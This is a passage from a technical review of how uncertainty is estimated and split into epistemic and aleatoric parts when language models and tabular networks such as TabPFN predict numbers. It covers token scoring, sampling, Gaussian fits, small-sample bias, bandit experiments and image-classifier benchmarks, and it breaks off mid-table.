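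Chung and colleagues compared the single vector with averages over up to 50 vectors built from random selections of the heads. The estimates differed by only 0.02 to 0.04, against an average of 1.30. This shows that the choice of heads hardly matters, but it doesn't show that the vectors are posterior samples, since 50 summaries of the same posterior would also agree. They call the link to posterior sampling "indirect and interpretive". Unlike the variational method, theirs has no proof that the estimate is an upper or lower bound on the true value. Adding the vector could raise the entropy above the total, which would make the epistemic part negative.

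They flipped a growing share of the example labels and used rank correlation to measure how closely the aleatoric estimate tracked that share. For Llama 2 70B on multiple-choice questions about word categories, the correlation was 0.798, compared with 0.734 for total entropy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 0.751 and 0.737. The small margin suggests that total entropy already contained most of the signal.

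They did not compare their method directly with the variational one because, they said, such methods typically need an external or instruction-tuned model to generate auxiliary data, or vary the number of examples. This objection applies to text, where someone has to write the rephrased questions, but for numerical inputs it is enough to add random noise. They did use the variational method to validate their test conditions on a two-dimensional toy problem.

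Once someone has chosen the heads, the intervention method needs only one extra prediction, but it requires access to the network's internals, labelled data for finding the heads, and tuning for each model. All the published tests involve labels or multiple-choice answers, for which the prediction is a single token. A number usually takes several tokens, so using the method for regression would require deciding how to intervene while the model generates the later digits, and then computing an entropy or variance for the full number.

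## How are entropy and variance estimated when the model writes numbers as text?

A language model gives probabilities for its next token only. For a label such as "yes" one token is enough, but a number such as 10.452 usually takes several. The probability of the whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, as *Learning Optimal Transport Plans Via Autoregressive Token Regression* (2026) sets out for networks trained to write numbers:

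$$p(t_1,\dots,t_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}).$$

The first token's entropy is a poor measure of how spread out the predicted numbers are. If a model writes one digit at a time, predictions between 9.9 and 10.1 can start with a 9 or a 1, while predictions between 4.0 and 4.9 all start with a 4. The first token's entropy would then be higher for the narrower range.

### Scoring candidate values

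In *LLM Processes* (2024), Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues turned token probabilities into a density. Every number from 1.0 up to 1.1 starts with "1.0", so the probability of that range is the product of three token probabilities: "1", the decimal point after "1", and "0" after "1.". If these are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the range has probability 0.09. Dividing by its width of 0.1 gives a density of 0.9, assuming the probability is spread evenly within the range. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes writing digits as building a histogram in several steps, in which each token picks a finer bin.

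The text "12" is also the start of 120 and 1,200, so Requeima and colleagues put an end marker after every number in the prompt and include the marker's probability in the score. The score for "12" still may not equal the model's probability for the range from 12 to 13, since the model could also have written 12.4. They checked the scores against histograms of 1,000 sampled numbers at each input, and the two looked similar.

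Scoring makes no assumption about the overall shape of the distribution. Song and Bahri (2025) argue in *Decoding-based Regression* that networks trained to write numbers as strings can approximate any numerical distribution. Requeima and colleagues showed that Llama-3-70B, a general language model, produced a prediction with two peaks when the examples in its prompt came from a two-peaked process.

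Scoring every plausible value can take longer than sampling. Requeima and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B with 50 examples in the prompt and 40 new inputs. Scoring one value per input took 4 seconds, and sampling took 259 seconds. That is about 0.10 seconds per score and, at their usual 50 samples per input, 0.13 seconds per sample. A grid from −15.0 to 15.0 in steps of 0.1 has 301 values, so scoring all of them would take more than four times as long as drawing 50 samples. A second decimal place would raise the number of values to 3,001.

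Splitting the uncertainty multiplies the computation needed. With five queries, ten sampled answers to each and ten shuffles of the examples, the auxiliary-query method needs 56 predictive distributions for a single input. That takes 560 samples if each shuffle supplies one. Scoring the 301-value grid under every shuffle would take 168,560 evaluations. Jayasekera and colleagues call this approach "prohibitively expensive" and sample instead.

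*JoLT* (Shysheya, Bronskill and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2024 method to tables with several columns to predict and makes the same choice, scoring every option for categories but recommending sampling for numbers. To evaluate a numerical prediction, it scores only the true value. Even this requires token probabilities, which are often unavailable for commercial models. The paper used only models that split numbers into single digits (Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5).

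### Sampling, and predicting the samples

To sample, a program has the model write the number many times and discards any output that isn't a number. The sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, should be 1. A lower temperature would favour the most likely digits and usually make the prediction look more certain than it is. Sampling requires only the model's text, not access to its token probabilities.

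A newer approach avoids generating numbers at prediction time. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained small networks called *probes* to estimate the distribution from Llama-2-7B's internal activity before the model writes the first digit. They took the training targets from 100 sampled continuations of each number series. One set of probes predicts the mean or median, and another predicts seven quantiles, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

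On synthetic series like those in training, the predicted 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's samples. The probe for the mean predicted the next value about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 samples. The intervals were less reliable on data unlike the training data. On real series, they contained 88.5% of samples when the probe predicting them was trained on other series from the same datasets, 82.1% when its training data excluded those datasets, and 67.7% when it was trained only on synthetic series.

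A probe of this kind estimates the total spread. Splitting that spread into epistemic and aleatoric parts would require running the probe again with auxiliary answers in the prompt. Seven quantiles also don't determine the variance or the entropy without an assumption about the distribution's shape between and beyond them. Piskorz and colleagues ruled out fitting a standard shape such as a Gaussian because the distribution may have several peaks.

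### The recipe for in-context regression

Jayasekera and colleagues fit a Gaussian to sampled values. Their program samples one value of y from each shuffled prompt, at temperature 1. It estimates the mean with a *trimmed mean*, the average after dropping the largest and smallest values. It estimates the standard deviation from the *interquartile range*, the width of the middle half of the samples, which for a Gaussian is 1.349 standard deviations. The Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation then replaces the samples, a step called *moment matching*.

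Trimming and the interquartile range reduce the effect of outliers. Suppose the ten samples are 2.1, 3.4, 4.0, 4.8, 5.5, 6.1, 6.6, 7.3, 8.9 and 59, where the last is probably 5.9 without its decimal point. The ordinary mean is 10.8 and the standard deviation is 17.1. The trimmed mean is 5.8, and the standard deviation estimated from the interquartile range is 2.2. The precaution is reasonable because Requeima and colleagues report occasional extreme values when sampling from the full distribution.

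With one sample per shuffle, the spread of the samples includes any differences between orders, which can be large. When Requeima and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B 20 points from a quadratic curve, its average error was 0.063 with the nearest points last and 0.146 with the points in random order. They therefore recommend sorting by distance, whereas Jayasekera and colleagues shuffle to bring the model closer to exchangeability. Measuring how much of the variance comes from the order would require at least two samples per order.

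### What the Gaussian fit builds in

If the fitted variance is $\hat v$, the fitted entropy is

$$\hat H=\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\hat v),$$

which depends on $\hat v$ alone and always increases with it. Total entropy and total variance must therefore rank inputs identically, whatever the shape of the model's real prediction and however few samples the program draws. Two plots of them show one result on two scales.

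The aleatoric estimates can differ only because the two versions average the fitted variances differently. Let $\hat v_u$ be the fitted variance after adding auxiliary answer u to the prompt. The variance version averages the $\hat v_u$, while the entropy version averages their logarithms, so its effective variance is the geometric mean, $\exp(\mathbb{E}_u[\ln\hat v_u])$. If two equally likely answers leave variances of 1 and 9, the effective variance is 5 in the variance version and 3 in the entropy version. The two versions can therefore rank inputs differently. An input where both answers leave a variance of 4 has less aleatoric uncertainty than this one by variance, but more by entropy.

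If $\hat v_u$ is the same for every answer, the two aleatoric estimates coincide and the epistemic ones are related by the logarithmic link, $\tfrac12\ln(1+V_e/V_a)$, with fitted variances replacing the true ones. The link held earlier because the posterior and the noise were Gaussian, but here it would hold even if neither was. Agreement between the two formulations is therefore weak evidence that they agree about the language model's actual predictions.

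The next table shows the fit's results for three pairs of equally likely hypotheses, assuming unlimited samples and auxiliary data that reveal the right hypothesis. The fitted mutual information in the last column uses the true total variance.

| Hypotheses | True total variance | Variance from interquartile range | Exact mutual information (nats) | Fitted mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
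| N(0,1) and N(2,1) | 2 | 2.43 | 0.337 | 0.347 |
| N(0,1) and N(20,1) | 101 | 220 | 0.693 | 2.308 |
| N(0,1) and N(0,9) | 5 | 2.56 | 0.186 | 0.255 |

For the pair far apart, the fit replaces two narrow peaks with one wide curve centred on 10, where the model would almost never place an answer. The estimated mutual information is more than three times its limit of ln 2, and it would keep growing with the distance between the peaks. The fit therefore removes one of the main differences between the entropy and variance formulations, which is that mutual information levels off.

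The other main difference, which arises when hypotheses have equal means, remains after a fit to the true variance but disappears after a fit to the interquartile range. In the last row, the interquartile range gives a total variance of 2.56. The remaining variances are still 1 and 9, with effective values of 5 and 3, so both aleatoric estimates exceed the total. The algorithm caps them at the total, which makes both epistemic estimates zero. The aleatoric estimates can exceed the total because the law of total variance applies to variances, and the square of a rescaled interquartile range is a variance only if the distribution is Gaussian.

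Estimating variance from the interquartile range filters out misplaced decimal points, but it can also ignore an unlikely hypothesis that is important and well founded. For example, if N(0,1) has probability 0.8 and N(−10,1) and N(10,1) have 0.1 each, the true variance is 21, but the estimate from the interquartile range is 1.73.

The Gaussian fit also affects later steps. The program draws its auxiliary answers from the fitted Gaussian at the query, so a model that would answer near 0 or near 20 gets answers near 10 added to its prompt. The program also fits a Gaussian to the pooled prediction, so the KL filter compares two Gaussians and can't detect a change from one peak to two if the mean and variance stay the same.

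A program can use token probabilities to estimate entropy without the fit or the grid. Entropy is the average of $-\ln p(y)$ over the model's own predictions, so the program can sample some numbers, compute each one's density from its token probabilities, and average the negative logarithms. For a Gaussian prediction, the standard error with ten samples is 0.22 nats. Shuffling requires more computation because the pooled density of a sample is its average density over all the orders. Ten samples and ten orders would need 100 scores, still far fewer than the grid needs.

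### Errors from small samples

Even if the prediction really is Gaussian, a fit to a few samples gives an entropy that is too low on average. The ordinary sample variance $s^2$ (with n − 1 in the denominator) is right on average, but the logarithm penalises an underestimate more than it rewards an equally large overestimate. For n independent samples the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H]-H=\tfrac12\Big[\psi\big(\tfrac{n-1}{2}\big)-\ln\tfrac{n-1}{2}\Big]\approx-\frac{1}{2(n-1)},$$

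where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.

| Samples | Average error in entropy (nats) | Standard deviation of the error (nats) | Relative standard deviation of the sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.14 | 0.40 | 71% |
| 10 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 47% |
| 20 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 32% |
| 50 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 20% |

Adding the missing amount back easily corrects the bias. The bias also cancels when the program subtracts one fitted entropy from another, if both use the same number of samples. If the total entropy came from 50 samples and each remaining entropy from five, the mutual information would be too high by about 0.12 nats, compared with a true value of only 0.144 nats at x = −3 in the earlier regression table.

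The same bias can make the two aleatoric estimates disagree even when the noise is constant. If every true remaining variance is 4 and each is estimated from five samples, the estimates vary, so their geometric mean is 3.05 in the long run even though their average is 4.

Random error is the larger problem. At x = −3 the total variance was 5.33, and a repeated query could recover 0.33 of epistemic variance. With ten samples, the total variance has a standard error of 2.5. Reducing this to 0.33 would take 513 samples, even ignoring any error in the remaining variance. The interquartile range protects against stray values, but with plentiful Gaussian data it needs about 2.7 times as many samples as the ordinary standard deviation for the same precision.

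Methods that compare group averages have a different bias. Suppose a program draws m answers under each of many settings, such as paraphrases or ensemble members, and takes the variance of the group means as the epistemic part. Each group mean contains the average of m noise terms, which has variance $V_a/m$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S^2_{\text{means}}\big]=V_e+\frac{V_a}{m}.$$

With $V_e=1.33$, $V_a=4$ and five answers per group, the variance of the group means is 2.13 on average, 60% too high. This is also where the baseline for the epistemic share given by Cox and colleagues comes from. The correction is to subtract the noise, estimated from the spread within groups:

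$$\hat V_e=S^2_{\text{means}}-\frac{s^2_{\text{within}}}{m}.$$

Here $s^2_{\text{within}}$ is the average of the groups' sample variances, each with m − 1 in the denominator. In the example, the correction subtracts 4/5 = 0.8 and leaves 1.33. The corrected estimate can be negative when the true value is small. Replacing negative values with zero brings back some of the upward bias in averages over many inputs.

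Jayasekera and colleagues subtract the average remaining variance from the total. This avoids the inflation because it doesn't use group means. The result still has the random error described above, and choosing the smallest of several estimates turns that error into a bias.

### The number of decimal places

The entropy of a number written as text depends on how many digits it has. If the distribution is smooth and d is the number of decimal places, each string stands for a range of width $10^{-d}$, and

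$$H_{\text{text}}[y]\approx H[y]+d\ln 10 .$$

Each extra decimal place adds about 2.30 nats of entropy because the last digit is nearly random. Requeima and colleagues add the same $d\ln 10$ when they convert a string's log-probability into a log-density. The term appears in the total entropy and in every hypothesis's entropy, so it cancels in the mutual information. The table shows this for the two lines that predict N(0,1) and N(2,1).

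| Written precision | Total entropy of the text (nats) | Aleatoric part (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 1.78 | 1.46 | 0.319 | 18% |
| One decimal place | 4.06 | 3.72 | 0.337 | 8% |
| Two decimal places | 6.36 | 6.02 | 0.337 | 5% |

Rounding to whole numbers loses only 0.018 nats of mutual information, although the rounding step is as large as the noise. However, the epistemic share of total entropy falls from 18% to 5% just because the numbers have more digits, so total entropies of text are comparable only between predictions written to the same precision. Extra digits barely change the variance, because rounding to steps of width δ adds only about δ²/12 to it, or 0.0008 for one decimal place.

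The formula fails if the last digit isn't close to random. If a model ended every number in 0 or 5 with equal probability, that digit would add only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of entropy. Formatting can add entropy too, since "3.5" and "3.50" are different strings for the same value.

Coarse rounding also distorts estimates based on the interquartile range. The numbers in the example regression prompt published by Jayasekera and colleagues have one decimal place, and one of their datasets has a noise level of 0.1 in two of its three clusters. If 0.1 is the standard deviation and the numbers in that dataset have the same precision, most samples take one of three or four values. A predicted mean of 3.0 then gives quartiles of 2.9 and 3.1 and an estimated standard deviation of 0.148, while a mean of 3.05 gives quartiles of 3.0 and 3.1 and an estimate of 0.074. The fitted entropy differs by 0.69 nats,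 although the spread before rounding is the same. In small samples, the middle half of the values may be identical, which gives a variance of zero and an entropy of minus infinity.

Changing the units of y changes the prompt a language model reads as well as the number of digits. Requeima and colleagues tested the effect with 75 points from a wavy line. When they rescaled y from the range [−1, 1] to [−1,000, 1,000], Llama-2-7B's average error, measured on the original scale, rose from 0.071 to 0.084. Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty could shift in the same way, so mutual information isn't fully independent of units when a model reads its data as text.

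## What have language model experiments on regression shown?

Jayasekera and colleagues ran both decompositions on regression tasks with three open-weight language models, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They describe their plots as having the expected shapes, but they report no scores that measure the results against the exact values or compare entropy with variance. Their only scored test with a numerical outcome is a game of repeated choices in which variance guides exploration. Further evidence comes from networks built for tabular data.

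### A straight line with constant noise

The linear task, which also produced the earlier regression table, has 15 examples from the line y = 3 − x with a noise standard deviation of 2. The researchers split the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts at 150 inputs from −15 to 15, then smoothed the curves by averaging over three sampled datasets. Most examples lie between −3 and 5, so nearly three quarters of the plotted range is extrapolation.

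A perfect aleatoric estimate would be a flat line, at 4 for variance and about 2.11 nats for entropy. The pattern described earlier, a nearly flat aleatoric estimate and an epistemic estimate that grows away from the examples, is for Qwen2.5-14B. Jayasekera and colleagues also plot both decompositions for the other two models but don't comment on them, and they mention no difference between the entropy and variance plots. Total entropy and total variance must rank inputs the same way, because both come from the same fitted Gaussian.

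The flatness of the aleatoric curve is hard to judge without numbers. As calculated earlier, even for an exact Bayesian model, the method's aleatoric variance should rise by 3 between x = 1 and x = −15. The aleatoric entropy should rise from 2.14 to 2.41 nats, a third of the rise in total entropy, which should be visible in a plot. If the language model's curve is flatter than that, the cause is something other than correct inference. For example, the model might rely too heavily on an auxiliary answer right next to the input, which would make its prediction too narrow.

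The design also limits how closely anyone could check the value of 4. The model has to infer the noise from 15 points, and a variance estimated from that many points around a fitted line has a standard error of 39%, so even a perfect learner could easily arrive at 2.4 or 5.6 from a single dataset. Averaging over three datasets reduces the standard error only to about 0.9.

The regression evidence is visual, although a numerical comparison would have been straightforward because the exact curves are known for this task. Jayasekera and colleagues did compute distances between curves for the proxy models described earlier, but on yes/no data. They also used a yes/no task to test whether epistemic uncertainty falls as examples are added. The regression evidence comes from synthetic data with one input variable and from 2024 models that are far weaker than current ones.

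### Three clusters with gaps between them

The other regression task has noise that depends on the input and regions with almost no data. The prompt contains 30 examples drawn from a pool of 200 points in three clusters.

| Centre of cluster | Rule | Noise | Average number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −7 | y = 0.75x + 1 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| x = −1 | y = 0.75x + 1 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| x = 5 | y = −0.5 | 2 | 15 |

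Jayasekera and colleagues used a single dataset. They report that the model accurately separates the noisy region from the low-noise ones, and that epistemic uncertainty grows with distance from the examples.

If the noise figures are standard deviations, as in the linear task, the true noise variance is 0.01 in the quiet clusters and 4 in the noisy one. The corresponding entropies are −0.88 and 2.11 nats. Inaccurate estimates are easier to miss on the variance plot. If a model estimated the quiet clusters' noise variance at 0.1, ten times too high, the error would hardly show on an axis that reaches 4, but the entropy would be too high by 1.15 nats.

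Whether uncertainty should rise in the gaps depends on what the model assumes. The two low-noise clusters lie on the same line, so a model that assumes a straight line there has about half as much epistemic variance at x = −4, midway between them, as at x = −7. A model that allows the curve to bend should be more uncertain in the gap. The data don't show which assumption is right, so the rise that Jayasekera and colleagues describe is reasonable, but there is no exact value to compare it with.

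This is also the one regression task in the paper where the two formulations should disagree about epistemic uncertainty. If a learner is given the noise level and fits each cluster separately, its epistemic variance at the centre of the noisy cluster, with 15 examples, is 4/15 = 0.27, and its mutual information is 0.032 nats. At the centre of a quiet cluster, with eight examples, its epistemic variance is 0.00125 and its mutual information is 0.059 nats. Epistemic variance is over 200 times higher in the noisy cluster, while mutual information is nearly twice as high in the quiet one.

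The experiment could not have detected this reversal, because even with 50 samples, a fitted entropy has a standard deviation of 0.10 nats, several times the difference between 0.032 and 0.059. A fair test would need far more samples per prediction, or a task in which the two rankings differ more.

### Choosing among five buttons

In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Jayasekera and colleagues took theirs from a 2024 study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues. Five buttons each pay 1 or 0. The best pays with probability p + 0.1 and the other four with probability p − 0.1, where p is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. The language model reads the past choices and rewards and predicts the reward of each button. A fixed rule then presses the button a with the highest value of

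$$Q(a)+\alpha\,U(a),$$

where Q is the predicted average reward, U is a measure of uncertainty and α (2 or 5) sets how strongly uncertainty attracts the agent. Rules of this type are called *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rules. The researchers compared epistemic variance with total variance as U, over 200 trials and ten runs per setting. No number has to be written digit by digit here, so the test concerns the variance decomposition rather than regression in the full sense.

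Total variance is a poor guide to exploration when rewards are 0 or 1. If the model predicts a reward with probability q, the total variance is q(1 − q), however often the agent has pressed the button. A button never tried and a button with 50 rewards in 100 presses can both have q = 0.5 and a total variance of 0.25, so total variance doesn't favor trying the new one. If all success rates were considered equally likely at the start, the epistemic variance would be 0.083 for the untried button and 0.0024 for the other.

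It can also favour the wrong button, because q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5. When p is above 0.5, the best button's success rate is further from 0.5 than the others', so its rewards are less noisy and it gets a smaller bonus. Suppose the agent has learned every success rate exactly. The best button's score then exceeds the others' by

$$0.2\,\big[1-\alpha(2p-1)\big].$$

| p | Margin at α = 2 | Margin at α = 5 |
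|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

Jayasekera and colleagues say that total variance leads to more bad choices whenever p exceeds 0.5. The formula shows that the harm also depends on α. At α = 2 the best button still ranks first in all three cases, but at α = 5 it ties with the others when p is 0.6 and ranks below them when p is 0.7. In an example run at p = 0.6 and α = 5, the model correctly predicted the highest reward for the best button throughout the last 50 trials, yet the total-variance rule never chose it.

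If rewards were Gaussian with equal noise for every button, total variance would exceed epistemic variance by the same constant for each button, so the two rules would make identical choices.

### The bandit results

The next table gives the mean regret per trial, which is the average reward lost by not pressing the best button. Mean regret would be 0.2 for an agent that never pressed the best button and 0.16 for one that pressed at random.

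| p | α | Qwen2.5-14B, epistemic | Qwen2.5-14B, total | Qwen2.5-7B, epistemic | Qwen2.5-7B, total | Llama-3.1-8B, epistemic | Llama-3.1-8B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.124 | 0.100 (doubtful) | 0.132 | 0.075 | 0.153 | 0.066 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.068 | 0.035 (wrong) | 0.061 | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.035 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.117 | 0.167 | 0.113 | 0.138 |
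| 0.7 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.092 | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.149 | 0.087 | 0.165 |

As printed, total variance has the lower regret in five of the six comparisons at p = 0.5, and epistemic variance has the lower regret in ten of the twelve at higher p. One of the two exceptions at higher p is Qwen2.5-14B at p = 0.6 and α = 2, where the paper reports 0.035 for total variance and 0.068 for epistemic variance. The 0.035 cannot be right, because the paper also reports that the worst three of those ten runs averaged 0.198, which puts the overall mean at 0.059 or more. Apart from the worst-three average, the row is identical to Llama-3.1-8B's, so it is probably a copying error, and the comparison is undecided. The other exception, for Llama-3.1-8B, has no such inconsistency.

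Qwen2.5-14B's regret for total variance at p = 0.5 and α = 5 is doubtful too. Seven of the ten runs reportedly never pressed the best button in the second half, which puts the regret of each at 0.1 or more, and the worst three averaged 0.198. The reported mean of 0.100 is therefore possible only if the other four failing runs pressed the best button on almost every trial of the first half and then stopped. The mean, its standard deviation and the median reward also all match the row for α = 2. The true regret is probably higher, which would shrink or reverse total variance's lead in that setting.

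Ten runs is a small sample for scores that vary this much. The standard error of the difference between two mean regrets ranges from 0.014 to 0.034. No difference at α = 2 reaches twice its standard error, but six of the nine at α = 5 do. Four of those six favour epistemic variance, all with p above 0.5, and two favour total variance, both at p = 0.5. This fits the formula, because total variance does clearly worse only where noise cancels or reverses the best button's lead.

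The total-variance rule did well at p = 0.5 partly because the epistemic rule explored too much. With α = 5 and Llama-3.1-8B, the epistemic rule's regret of 0.153 is barely better than that of random pressing. With Qwen2.5-14B in the same setting, the least-tried button still received 24 presses on average. After 24 presses, an exact Bayesian learner's epistemic variance is about 0.009, which at α = 5 adds less than 0.05 to the score, too little to offset a difference of 0.2 in average reward. Either the model's epistemic estimate shrinks too slowly, or its predicted rewards don't distinguish the buttons well. Falck and colleagues had already found that epistemic uncertainty shrank slowly in some older models on coin tosses.

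The epistemic rule's clearest advantage is that every run pressed the best button at least once in its second half. Under total variance, between 10% and 80% of runs never did, depending on the setting. The least-tried button got about one to three presses under total variance and three to 29 under epistemic variance. The average regret of the worst three runs was lower for epistemic variance in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and both exceptions were for Llama-3.1-8B.

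UCB1, a standard method that uses no language model and bases its bonus on the number of presses, scored 0.094 at every p. The epistemic rule beat it in eight of nine cases at α = 2 but in only two of nine at α = 5, so the choice of α mattered about as much as the choice of uncertainty measure. Instruction-tuned models that chose buttons by reasoning in writing scored 0.107, 0.076 and 0.087 as p rose. The paper prints the same three figures for all three models, although it describes a separate baseline for each, so the figures may all belong to one model.

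Jayasekera and colleagues did not test an entropy version. Total entropy would share both faults of total variance, because for a yes/no reward it also depends only on q and peaks at 0.5. Mutual information would differ slightly from epistemic variance. For an exact learner that starts with all success rates equally likely, the epistemic variance after k presses is q(1 − q)/(k + 3), and the mutual information is roughly 1/(2(k + 3)). For buttons pressed equally often, the epistemic variance bonus is therefore 1.5 times as large at q = 0.6 as at q = 0.8, while the mutual information bonuses are nearly equal. This difference may be too small to matter, since Russo and Van Roy found that variance and information performed almost equally well with yes/no rewards.

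### Networks built for tables

TabPFN, the network for tables introduced earlier, avoids several of the problems with writing numbers as text. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) uses such networks as stand-ins for costly evaluations. For a numerical target, version 2 of TabPFN outputs probabilities for many narrow ranges at once. The variance and entropy of the prediction follow directly from these probabilities, without sampling or a Gaussian fit, so the two formulations can lead to different conclusions.

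The output still gives only the total uncertainty. *CLEAR* (2025) notes that TabPFN's estimates mix the aleatoric and epistemic parts, and the benchmark likewise uses total variance to measure uncertainty. Liu et al. trained transformers on linear regression to predict both a mean and a variance. If such a network learns from outcomes alone, its best variance prediction is also the total, because it has to include uncertainty about the regression line as well as the noise.

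Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, recover the split by watching how the prediction changes as examples arrive. Their program gives the network the first example, then the first two, and so on up to all n, and records the prediction at the input of interest each time. Large late changes mean that the network is still learning. Their theorem concerns the probability of an event, such as y falling in a given range. TabPFN's predicted mean is a weighted sum of such probabilities, so the same formula gives its epistemic variance:

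$$V_e\approx\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}k^2\,(\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_{k-1})^2,$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the predicted mean after k examples. Subtracting this from the total variance leaves the aleatoric part.

A simple average shows why the formula works. When the prediction is the average of the examples so far, the k-th example moves it by 1/k times that example's distance from the previous average. Multiplying this change by k and squaring gives the squared distance, which averages about 4 if the noise variance is 4. With 15 examples the formula gives 4/15 = 0.27, which is also the exact epistemic variance at the centre of the linear task.

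The method needs only n predictions and no generated data, but it is an approximation for large n. With Gaussian noise, the sum of n squared changes has a relative standard deviation of about 37% when n is 15 and 5% when n is 753, the size of one of the paper's real datasets. That dataset records whether people were in paid work. Fortini and colleagues plotted TabPFN's predicted probability of working against family income, and their 95% bands for epistemic uncertainty resembled those from a textbook Bayesian logistic regression.

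They report that the bands' actual coverage approaches the stated level as the number of examples grows. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more examples and is highest in sparse regions inside the range of the data. The restriction to this range matters because exact epistemic variance in regression grows fastest outside it. A measure based on changes in the prediction will be low wherever new examples no longer change the prediction, even if the network is ignoring them.

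It is also unclear whether TabPFN meets the theorem's conditions. Fortini and colleagues note that earlier tests found violations of the martingale property, and that tests of a weaker condition were inconclusive. Their own theorem has even weaker conditions, but their evidence that these hold comes from a small transformer trained on coin tosses. Ng and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify such conditions theoretically for networks like TabPFN, and call for a set of empirical checks instead.

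The entropy decomposition has been tested less on regression than the variance decomposition. Fortini and colleagues applied it to TabPFN only for classification, where aleatoric uncertainty dominated near the boundaries between overlapping classes. They describe their decomposition as the first for this type of network that needs no simulated future data.

The bandit's central problem also arises with these networks. According to Fortini and colleagues, existing methods that use TabPFN to search for the best input explore based on total variance, so they return to noisy regions too often. As with the buttons, this matters only if the noise differs between inputs.

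*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that TabPFN's uncertainty depends closely on the synthetic datasets its designers chose for training, which act as its prior. *TabCUQ* (2026) warns that even the sign of an estimated average can be an artefact of bias from having few examples or of variation between sets of examples. Epistemic variance describes the spread of plausible means around the network's prediction, so it can be small even when all those means are biased in the same direction.

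## Do the estimates separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice?

If the split works, adding data should lower the epistemic estimate, and unfamiliar inputs should raise it. The aleatoric estimate should follow the noise in the outcomes and stay about the same as data accumulate. Jayasekera and colleagues saw roughly this pattern on a yes/no task with a single numerical input, x. As they put more examples in the prompt, the epistemic estimate fell at all seven inputs they tracked, and fell fastest at the two that lay among the examples. The aleatoric estimate was highest at x = 0, where both answers were about equally likely, and stayed fairly stable.

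The estimates separate the two kinds of uncertainty only if each one changes with its own kind and not with the other. Showing that the epistemic estimate falls with more data and rises on unfamiliar inputs doesn't establish this, because total uncertainty tends to do the same. Most tests of separation have used image classifiers.

### Image classifiers

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh presented the first large test, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, at NeurIPS 2024. They applied the entropic decomposition to twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, such as ensembles, and compared how the aleatoric and epistemic parts ranked images. The rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, and was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset. According to the review on ICLR Blogposts, the aleatoric and epistemic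 estimates were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, and also at predicting disagreement among human annotators.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data, which leaves models with more to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, the highest rank correlation they found between epistemic estimates and annotator disagreement, their proxy for true noise. That figure is only a rough guide, because errors in the proxy may be lowering all these correlations. Even the best estimate from almost every method had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with annotator disagreement.

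They did find one pair of estimates with a correlation of only 0.15. The first came from an ordinary classifier and the second from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis method was also the best at detecting corrupted images, but they had trained it on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity.

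Later work qualified these results. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that an ensemble with the entropy decomposition separated the two kinds of uncertainty best, though not completely. On ImageNet, its epistemic estimates were unaffected by aleatoric uncertainty, but its aleatoric estimates still changed with epistemic uncertainty.

A low correlation does not prove success either, since two sets of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. In object tracking, *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) built the two estimates separately and found correlations no larger than 0.082. As a further check, it reports that epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.57 to 0.24 as the detection model grew. That fall need not reflect a real drop in epistemic uncertainty, because *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification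 and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes an "epistemic collapse" in which the epistemic estimate vanishes as networks get larger.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Ritter and Mucsányi, 2026) provides 13 partly synthetic tabular datasets with known posteriors. Researchers can use them to compare each estimate with the exact value of the quantity it estimates, which is a better test than comparing it with annotator disagreement.

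### Does the choice of entropy or variance affect the overlap?

Under the variance formulation, some overlap is correct even when inference is exact. Suppose we start with a uniform prior on each of two coins' probability of heads, then toss each coin 20 times and get 10 heads from one and 1 from the other.

| Result | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
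|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 heads in 20 tosses | 0.239 | 0.0109 | 0.671 | 0.0222 |
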